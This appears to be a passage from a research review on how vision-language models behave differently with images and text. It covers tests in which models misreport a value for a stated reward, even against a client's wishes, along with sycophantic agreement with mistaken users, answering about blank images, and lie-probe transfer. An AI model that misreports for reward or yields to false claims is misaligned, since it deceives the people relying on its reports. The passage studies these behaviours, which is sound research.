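Still, this is one pair of models, and the offset explains refusal in only one of them. The Clean version moved along its text-derived refusal direction, but the Mixed version did not, so safety training may have given it a different mechanism for refusing. Researchers could test the role of training by fine-tuning one model on increasing amounts of image safety data and measuring the threshold and the offset at each stage. If the data also included harmless requests with images that the model should answer, they could see whether it learns to recognise harm or just to refuse when it receives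 an image.

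## Misreporting for a stated reward, from an image and from text

How often a model reports the truth can also depend on whether it gets its information from an image or from text. In one experiment, a stated reward favoured a false value. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave that value in all 120 scenes when the prompt stated the true value as text, and in 87 of 120 when the model had to read the true value from an image. The image didn't make the model more honest. Of the other 33 reports, 13 were false in some other way, and the model gave the rewarded value more often when the prompt added that the client wanted the truth.

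### Misreports and misreadings

Honesty here means reporting a value that the model can read, even when a stated reward favours a different one. A mistaken user puts a different kind of pressure on the model, by asserting something false. Other researchers define honesty more broadly. *MoHoBench* (2025) measures whether models decline questions that an image can't answer, and *Debate with Images* covers models that hide, exaggerate or invent visual details. The narrow definition is easier to test because each scene has one true value and one rewarded value.

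A false report can have two causes. If a gauge shows 10 and the model reports 13, it may have read 10 and changed the number, which is a misreport, or it may have misread the gauge as 13. Studies of text-only models have a similar problem, because a model can be wrong without lying. MASK, a text benchmark described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), first elicits what a model takes to be true and then tests whether the model contradicts it under pressure. The lie-detection experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. For images, the equivalent is to test separately whether the model can read the value.

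### One scene in detail

In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) built such a test from simple drawn scenes. Each shows a horizontal axis numbered from 0 to 20, a red circle above one of the numbers, and a few other shapes. The prompt tells the model that it advises a client who can't see the scene and will move to exactly the number the model reports. The prompt also states which outcome earns the model the highest payment.

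Suppose the circle is above 10 and the payment is highest if the client ends at 13. If *x* is the true coordinate, *r* the report, and *d* the rewarded side (+1 for right, −1 for left), the error towards the reward is

$$e = (r-x)\,d.$$

| Report | *e* | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | rewarded value |
| 10 | 0 | true value |
| 11 or 12 | 1 or 2 | partial shift |
| 14 to 20 | 4 to 10 | overshoot |
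| 0 to 9 | −10 to −1 | wrong direction |

You can't tell from the report alone what the model read. A model that misreads the circle as 13 and honestly reports that number gives the rewarded value, while one that misreads it as 7 and adds 3 gives the true value by accident.

Each model therefore receives every scene in three conditions: only the picture, only a sentence stating the coordinate, or both. The rest of the prompt is identical.

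Two controls test whether the model can do the task. In the neutral reading test, the model only has to say, in a fresh conversation, which number the circle is above. The other control tests whether it can read the value and shift it, by replacing the reward with a plain instruction to report the coordinate plus or minus 3. In another version of the prompt, the reward favours the true value.

The models had to answer with a single number in a fixed format, so shorter reasoning on images can't explain a difference between the conditions.

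### Rewarded reports from text and from images

The table shows the results on 120 scenes. The last four columns give the number of reports that were off by exactly 3 on the requested or rewarded side. Hasani Balyani tested InternVL3 in a follow-up with the same prompts.

| Model | Read correctly | Text | Combined | Image | Image, plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 87 | 120 |
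| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 115 | 120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75 | 19 | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| InternVL3 2B | 82 | 120 | 120 | 28 | 44 |

For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, there were 33 scenes where only the text version produced the rewarded value and none where only the image version did. If the form made no difference, each of these scenes would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of so lopsided a split would be

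$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{33} \approx 2\times 10^{-10}.$$

The larger Qwen2.5-VL had only five such scenes. All five differed in the same direction, but the same calculation gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant. The model gave the rewarded value in all 1,200 further trials with reworded rewards, half with text and half with images.

Misreading is an unlikely explanation for the smaller Qwen model. It passed the neutral reading test on every scene, although that test can't show what the model read in a different conversation. Better evidence is that the model reported the right number from all 120 images when an almost identical prompt rewarded the true value. It also shifted the number correctly every time it received the plain instruction.

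Gemma 3 and InternVL3 often misread the scenes, so their gaps could come largely from perception.

In all four models, adding the coordinate as text to the image prompt raised the number of rewarded reports to about the text-only level. The gap therefore depends on whether the model has to get the number from the picture, not on whether an image is present. By contrast, even a blank image can change whether a model refuses.

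### Where the larger Qwen model also shows a gap

The 7-billion-parameter model does show a gap between text and images on 60 harder scenes, where only every fifth number on the axis had a label. It gave the rewarded value in all 60 text versions and in 19 image versions. For the 42 scenes it had read correctly in the neutral test, it gave the rewarded value in all 42 text versions and in 17 image versions.

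The smaller model's gap was even wider on the hard scenes, at 55 against 10, but its reading may have got worse in the longer prompt. The scenes came in pairs that differed only in the circle's position. In the neutral test, the smaller model's answer moved in the right direction in all 30 hard pairs, but it did so in only 20 when the model had to report to a client, with a reward for the truth. The larger model's answer moved in the right direction in 29 of the 30 pairs in both tests.

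A mirrored axis, numbered from 20 down to 0, gave a cleaner result. The larger model read all 60 mirrored scenes correctly in the neutral test and when the reward was for the correct value. For the test that rewarded a false value, Hasani Balyani left out eight scenes where the text version produced a number off the scale. In the remaining 52, the model gave the false value for 31 scenes shown as images and 51 given as text. The prompt described the reward in slightly different words, but the model had followed an almost identical wording every time on the ordinary axis. So the gap isn't confined to the smallest Qwen model, although this comparison was exploratory.

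### Why fewer rewarded reports don't mean more honesty

Of the smaller Qwen model's 120 image reports, 87 gave the rewarded value, 20 gave the true value, 9 overshot the rewarded value, 3 moved away from it and 1 moved only part of the way towards it. If the image had made the model more honest, all 33 reports that did not give the rewarded value should have been true, but 13 were false.

Many of the other false reports look like failed attempts to obtain the reward. A pilot with the same model on 100 other scenes produced 12 reports that were neither true nor rewarded. Four were off by 6 in the rewarded direction, as if the model had applied the shift of 3 twice. For example, with the circle at 8 and a reward for reporting 5, it reported 2. Two more were off by 3 in the opposite direction.

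Such errors can also hide the gap from an evaluation that measures only the average shift towards the reward. A true report lowers this average, and an overshoot raises it again. In the main experiment, the smaller Qwen model's average shift was 3.00 units with text and 2.74 with images. The difference was not significant, even though the number of rewarded reports fell by more than a quarter.

The model's 20 true reports don't look much like honesty either. It gave 18 of them when the reward was to the left and only two when the reward was to the right, although there were 60 scenes of each kind. An honest model would have no reason to treat the two sides differently.

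The plain instruction also asks for a number that will mislead the client, and the model complied in every image scene, so it was willing to report false values from images.

Gemma 3 shows the same problem without any images. With text, it gave the rewarded value in only 19 of 120 scenes, but this doesn't indicate honesty, because it never gave the true value. Its other 101 reports were partial shifts, overshoots or shifts in the wrong direction. Given the plain instruction as text, it shifted the number correctly in all 30 scenes tested, so it could do the arithmetic.

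### A client who wants the truth

In the main experiment, the prompt doesn't mention what the client wants. Hasani Balyani added a sentence saying that the client wants to end at the circle's true coordinate, which puts the reward in direct conflict with the client's interest.

Both Qwen models and InternVL3 still gave the rewarded value in every text scene. With images, the smaller Qwen model gave it in 116 scenes, up from 87, and its true reports fell from 20 to 4. This is the best evidence that its true reports didn't come from concern for the client.

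The other two models did give more true reports. With text, Gemma 3's true reports rose from 0 to 96 out of 120. It may be following whatever aim the prompt gives the client rather than avoiding falsehood, because when another version of the prompt left out the payment and said that the client should end 3 units to one side of the circle, Gemma 3 gave that false value in all 120 text scenes. With images, InternVL3's true reports rose from 38 to 62. InternVL3 could be responding to the client's wishes, but the same sentence had no effect on its text reports.

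### Writing the reading before the report

Asking the smaller Qwen model to write down its reading nearly closed the gap between image and text. The prompt asked for two numbers, the circle's coordinate and the report to the client. When the reading came first, the model read all 120 images correctly and reported the rewarded value for 117 of them, compared with 120 for text.

When the report came first, the model still stated the right coordinate for 118 images, but it had given the rewarded value in only 55 of those scenes, compared with 94 for text. The two prompts differ only in the order of the numbers, so asking for both can't explain the improvement when the coordinate came first. A number the model has already written is available as text when it produces the next one, much as naming a pictured landmark can help a model recall facts about it.

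When InternVL3 wrote its reading first, it read 84 scenes correctly and reported the rewarded value for all 84, so its gap between text and images came mostly from misreading. On the 53 scenes Gemma 3 read correctly, it still reported the rewarded value more often from text (24 times) than from images (13 times).

For the smaller Qwen model, then, a step that improves accuracy on many image tasks also makes misreporting more reliable.

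### How the prompt describes the reward

Hasani Balyani also described the reward in five other ways. The table shows how often the smaller Qwen model gave the rewarded value across 120 scenes.

| How the wording identifies the rewarded value | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units to one side of where the circle truly is | 7 | 3 |
| 3 units to one side of its actual coordinate | 68 | 7 |
| 3 units to one side of its true position | 101 | 25 |
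| Its true coordinate plus or minus 3 | 120 | 105 |
| Its true coordinate plus or minus 3, with the side also named | 120 | 104 |

The model gave significantly fewer rewarded reports from the image than from text with every wording except the first, which led to few even from text. But changing the wording affected the model's behaviour much more than switching from text to image. Rewarded reports from text ranged from 7 to 120 across the wordings, which is hard to attribute to a stable tendency towards honesty.

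The two wordings that spell out the addition or subtraction produced the most rewarded reports and fairly small gaps. With the other wordings, the model has to work out that "right" means adding, which may be harder when it also has to read the number from a picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original wording also spelled out the sum, and the model still fell short in 33 image scenes.

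Payment itself seems to matter. When the prompt described the same false value as the client's goal, without any payment, the model gave it in all 120 image scenes. Unlike a plain instruction or a goal, a payment doesn't directly state where the client should end up, so the model has to infer what to report. But the sentence about the client wanting the truth also raised the number of rewarded reports, without making that inference easier. Hasani Balyani doesn't know why rewards are harder to follow.

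### Limits and possible causes

The experiments covered four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They included no large, proprietary or reasoning models. The evidence for a gap that misreading doesn't explain comes almost entirely from the two Qwen models. Qwen3-VL 4B failed the entry test because it kept reasoning, and it left 16 of 30 answers unfinished even with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The scenes test only one skill, reading a position on a scale.

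The reward was also simulated. The prompts described a research task and stated that no real money was involved, so a model might treat the payment as another instruction about what to output. The results would then reflect how models follow indirect instructions as much as how honest they are.

Late processing of image content could explain why a written number helps. If the value becomes usable only in later layers, the model may have too few layers left to work out what the reward favours. However, it had enough layers to apply a plain instruction or a goal with no reward attached. Back-patching the visual tokens would test this explanation. If rewarded reports from images rose from 87 towards 120, and copying tokens from an unrelated scene had no such effect, late processing would be a likely cause.

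Hasani Balyani measured only the models' outputs, so the experiments can't show whether a model that reports 13 still represents the circle as being at 10.

### Lie and truth probes on images

Researchers have trained probes to detect such differences in text-only models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight of them. One is a linear probe trained on true and false statements, such as ones about cities. Another is a follow-up question to the model about whether its previous answer was a lie.

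No published study appears to have tested whether a lie or truth probe trained on text detects misreports about images. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) notes that research on truth directions has used text-only models, while probing of VLMs has focused on hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't there. *Mirage Probes* (2026), for example, looks for answers that don't depend on the image, using labels based on how the model responds when the image is missing. A model may give a wrong answer of this kind without having read the right value.

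In the closest test, Choi, Choi and colleagues (*The Truth Stays in the Family*, 2026) trained a probe for each attention head to distinguish truthful from hallucinated answers about a given context, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores of the text model Vicuna-7B correlated at about 0.51 to 0.64 with those of two LLaVA models built from it, even though the probes for the two kinds of model used different datasets and modalities. The correlation with an unrelated text model was close to zero.

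Choi and colleagues then strengthened the heads in VLMs that had scored high in the text model, and this reduced hallucination. So heads that are informative in a text model tend to remain informative after training on images. But they transferred only the scores, not the probes, and a head can be equally informative about text and images while separating true from false answers along a different direction for each. The researchers' probes also detect answers that don't fit the context, whether or not the model could have given the right answer.

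Some directions derived from text do work on images. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding text-derived emotion vectors to Qwen3-VL's visual tokens raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of images, compared with 5.34 for image-derived vectors. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* tested eight concepts, not including honesty, and found that text vectors recovered more than 80% of the effect of image vectors for seven of them, in at least one part of each model.

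Truth probes may transfer less well, because they often fail on new kinds of text. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks rely on nearly separate sets of features. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites evidence that detectors' results vary with the setting and type of lie, and warns against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of a model's beliefs.

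A probe that finds the right direction could still mislabel reports from images, because a constant offset between image and text activations would shift all its image scores by the same amount. Suppose positive scores mean a lie, and that for text, truthful reports score −1 and lies score +1. If the offset adds 2, the scores for images become 1 and 3. The probe would then label every report from an image a lie, even though its scores still separate lies from truthful reports perfectly. A fair test should therefore measure both how many reports from images the probe labels correctly and how well it ranks lies above truthful reports.

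The test would also need true and false reports from the same prompt, or the probe might learn to detect the sentence about the reward. The smaller Qwen model's reports from text under the original wording are unsuitable because all 120 are false. When the prompt includes the sentence about the client's wishes, Gemma 3's reports from text would work better, since 96 are true and 24 give the rewarded value. Researchers could train a probe on those reports and apply it to the images that Gemma 3 reads correctly, but Gemma 3 misreads images so often that few misreports would be left to detect.

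## Agreement with mistaken users, and other trained dispositions

Models also agree with a mistaken user more often when the evidence is an image than when it is a written description. Models' weaker perception of images could explain much of this, because it can be reasonable to abandon an uncertain interpretation when someone disagrees. Moral judgements, social bias and stated confidence also differ between images and text, but the evidence for these differences is only behavioural.

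### A blue shirt, shown or described

Suppose a photograph shows a boy in a blue shirt, and the user insists that the shirt is red. In the text version, the model receives a sentence describing a boy in a blue shirt, followed by the same claim from the user. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with the user despite the evidence.

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared six VLMs' answers to questions about images with their answers about descriptions. The yes-or-no questions covered the presence, number, position and colour of objects. The models answered each question first without a user opinion and then with six different ones, such as a hesitant suggestion of the wrong answer. A flip is any answer that differs from the one given without an opinion. The table shows five of the six models.

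| Model | Flips, image | Flips, description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 7.5% |

Some flips are corrections rather than sycophancy, because three of the six opinions support the right answer. A model that makes more mistakes from images has more to correct. When given no opinion, InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 683 out of 800 from images and 795 from descriptions.

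The scores under pressure are more direct evidence. When the user suggested the wrong answer, that model's score fell to 440 with images and stayed at 795 with descriptions. LLaVA-Next's score fell from 693 to 342 with images and from 785 to 612 with descriptions.

Other results depend on the kind of pressure. GPT-4o's image score rose from 677 to 714 when the user suggested a wrong answer. But when the user simply rejected a correct answer, it scored 513 with images and 750 with descriptions. InternVL2-8B scored higher with images in that test, at 313 compared with 128 with descriptions.

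A high flip rate can also come from a bias towards one answer. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked models whether pictures showed something morally wrong, then disagreed with each verdict. On one set of 600 pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B reversed 73% of its verdicts. It first said that 27% of the pictures showed something wrong. After the disagreement it said that all of them did, even when the user had just objected to that answer.

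### When giving way is reasonable

Pi and colleagues suggest that models are less confident about images because developers train them on images after text, and much less. That can't be the whole cause, since GPT-4o was trained on images and text together and also changes its answer more often with images.

The descriptions also make the task easier because they state the answer. The model only has to repeat "blue" from the description, whereas with the photograph it has to find the boy and judge the colour of his shirt.

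This difference alone could produce the gap. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, the model's reading is right with probability *a*, and the user is right with probability *u*. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

$$P = \frac{a(1-u)}{a(1-u) + (1-a)u}.$$

Suppose the model trusts the user equally in both versions, with *u* = 0.8. If it reads a description with *a* = 0.99, *P* is 0.96 and it should keep its answer. If it reads the photograph with *a* = 0.7, *P* is 0.37 and it should switch.

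Some of the results fit this account. On a broader set of image questions, Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 34.4% of its wrong answers when the user was right, but abandoned only 13.0% of its right answers when the user was wrong. Its wrong answers were probably less certain, which would explain why it changed them more often.

Pi and colleagues also lowered the resolution of the images to make them harder to read. At a sixteenth of the resolution, flips rose from 19.5% to 22.2% in InternVL2-8B and from 18.6% to 22.3% in LLaVA-Next. These increases are small compared with the gaps of roughly 5 to 13 points between images and descriptions, and the researchers didn't measure confidence directly.

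GPT-4o's results are some evidence that perception doesn't fully explain the difference between images and text. When the user gave no opinion, it scored almost the same from images (677) as from descriptions (690), yet it changed its answers more often with images when the user did give one. But similar scores don't guarantee that it was equally certain of its answers in both cases, and 690 is oddly low for questions whose answers are in the text.

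Counting only questions that the model first answers correctly also reduces the influence of misreading. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) did this with five recent reasoning models, using only images. When pressured in a single prompt, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 60% (Mistral Small 4) of cases. Models clearly abandon correct readings, although some of the correct initial answers may have been lucky guesses, especially on the yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where the models' reasoning yielded to the pressure most often.

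Islam and colleagues then took questions on which a model had given in to every kind of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The image and the user's claim stayed in the prompt. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of cases on mathematics problems and 31.4% on pathology images. The written reasoning therefore affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model. It also has no version that replaces the images with text descriptions, so it can't explain the gap between the two.

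The only internal evidence on that gap concerns attention. After Pi and colleagues added a user opinion, the share of layer 10's attention on visual tokens fell to 59% of its earlier level, and the share on text tokens fell to 66%. They did not test whether changing the attention would make the model resist the user, so the larger fall may not affect the answer.

A fairer comparison would replace the image with the model's own description of it, written before the user gives an opinion. Any misreading would then be the same in both versions. Asking for a description after the user has spoken doesn't provide this comparison, and it can make the model easier to persuade. When Pi and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image, reflect and then answer, it abandoned 35.1% of its right answers, up from 13.0%, but also corrected 60.0% of its wrong ones, up from 34.4%.

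Training the model on examples of the same three steps worked better. The model abandoned only 3.5% of its right answers and still corrected 28.9% of its wrong ones. With ordinary fine-tuning to resist misleading users, these rates were 0.6% and 6.2%, so the model mostly kept its answers, whether right or wrong.

### Hiding the text during the first look

The order in which a model receives an image and a misleading text also matters. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 pictures of strange scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing something more ordinary. For example, a picture might show someone eating soup with a fork while the sentence mentions a spoon. The sentence serves as outside information, like a caption, not as the user's opinion.

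In the one-step version, the model receives the picture, the text and the question together, with an instruction to prioritize the picture. In the two-step version, the model first describes the picture. A second call then receives that description, the text and the question, but not the picture. Lai and Huang ran the two-step version both with the false text visible during the first step and with it hidden.

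| Model | One step | Two steps, text visible | Two steps, text hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 scores 56 points higher when it first writes an account of what it sees, even with the false text visible. Hiding the text adds another 20.5 points. So the text affects what the model reports seeing, but most of the loss in the one-step version can be avoided without hiding it. Once the model has put what it sees into words, it can compare one text with another. The second prompt also tells it to prefer a confident visual account that contradicts the text, which must help.

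Hiding the text raises accuracy by only 3.5 to 8.2 points in four of the other models, and it lowers Kimi-K2.5's accuracy. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct does best in one step. The wording of the false text also affects accuracy. Gemini wrote the original sentences. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% in one step and 85.0% in two steps with the text hidden at first.

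These results show at which stage of a written procedure the text does harm, but because they are purely behavioural, they can't show in which layers the text overrides the image.

### Answering when the image is blank

Even when it has no evidence, a model may also give the kind of answer a user expects. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open VLMs on 1,000 questions about pictures, replacing each picture with a black image. The blank images in the refusal experiments did not replace pictures that the questions were about.

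They first checked whether the model registered that the picture was missing. They measured how much the black image raised the probability of statements such as "The image is completely black", and required an average increase of about 4.5 times per token. Next, they measured how much the black image changed the probabilities of the model's output. Finally, another model judged whether the response answered or declined.

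In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the model registered the black image and its output probabilities changed substantially, but it answered anyway. In another 18.6%, the model registered the black image but its output probabilities changed little, and it answered in about 70% of those cases. Models therefore registered the black image and still answered in about 41% of all cases. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9% instead of 28.1% because it had counted many explicit refusals as answers.

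The newer Qwen models do much better. The rate behind the 28.1% figure was 25.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 40.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only 3.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Pixtral-12B had the highest rate, at 71.8%. Hong and Quan suspect that later training explains Qwen3-VL's lower rates, but the two generations differ in many other ways.

Some of these answers may be less fabricated than they seem. About a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is the correct answer when the image is black.

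Hong and Quan trained linear probes that told black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, including models that nearly always answered anyway. The activations therefore encode that the picture is missing, but the probes don't show whether this affects the decision to answer. The experiment also has no mistaken user and no text version, such as a question about a missing description, so it can't show whether models are more willing to answer without evidence when the missing evidence is an image than when it is text.

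### Moral judgements

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same moral dilemmas in three forms. The text version is a typed description. The image version shows the scene in the style of a sandbox game, with the description written into the picture. In the caption version, the model first describes the scene and copies out the writing in the picture, then answers from what it wrote.

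One experiment gave models dilemmas in which acting saves some people and sacrifices others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. When they were presented as images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted with text but almost always acted with images.

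Most models responded to captions much as they did to typed text, so the extra detail in the scene is unlikely to explain the change in this experiment. All six could copy the writing with more than 95% similarity. But as with arithmetic, a model that can copy numbers from an image may still fail to use them when it answers. If a model's answers barely change with the ratio, that failure could be the reason as easily as different moral priorities.

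Yang and colleagues propose that images trigger something like human intuition, while text leads to deliberation. They have no evidence for this from inside the models, and their results on personal characteristics show why it is hard to infer from behaviour. With images, preferences between groups such as children and adults shrank towards zero, yet the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions attributed to personal characteristics rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images. Both can be true because the shares must add up to 100%, so if the numbers of lives stop mattering, the share for characteristics grows even when their effect is weak.

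The change varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the ratios more consistently across the three forms, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version. However, Gemini refused many dilemmas when they were presented as text or captions and almost none when they were presented as images, so its refusals changed more than its trade-offs.

### Social bias and stated confidence

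*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o for social bias when students were shown in generated pictures and when they were described in text. In one test, the model chooses between two equally qualified students who differ in one characteristic. A bias score of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means the model always prefers the same group. For race, the score was 0.009 with text and 0.187 with pictures. For social and economic status, it was 0.063 with text and 0.154 with pictures.

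The image and text versions may not match fully in content, because a picture also shows clothes, expression and surroundings, any of which could affect the choice. The model might also be more careful when text names a student's race than when a picture only implies it. This evidence is behavioural and comes from one model.

The comparison of stated confidence is closer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, used problems with equivalent content in both forms, such as a function shown as a graph or written as an equation. They sorted each model's *n* answers into ten groups *B* by stated confidence and calculated the calibration error:

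$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Nine of ten models were worse calibrated with images than with text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a calibration error of 0.43 with images and 0.20 with text, and GPT-4.1 had errors of 0.22 and 0.13. OpenAI's o3 was the exception, with an error of 0.04 with images and 0.08 with text.

A model can show this gap without expressing confidence any differently. Suppose it always states 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time with text and 60% with images. Its calibration error is 0 with text and 0.35 with images, because it doesn't lower its stated confidence when it is less accurate. Xuan and colleagues measured only stated confidence, so the results don't show whether the models have an internal signal of uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

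This complicates the explanation that models are sycophantic about images because they are less confident in them. A model might state high confidence in its answer about an image and still change it when a user disagrees. Recording the model's stated confidence before the user disagrees would show whether it changes less confident answers more often, and whether it still changes answers about images more often than answers about text at the same level of confidence.

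### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Training a model to give one kind of harmful answer can make it behave badly in other contexts, but no published study appears to have tested this effect using the same questions as images and as text. In the closest experiment, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to give racist answers about photographs of faces. The model then scored 70.7 out of 100 for misalignment on questions about other photographs and 41.2 on text prompts. However, the two tests used different questions and the training examples all contained images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the image.
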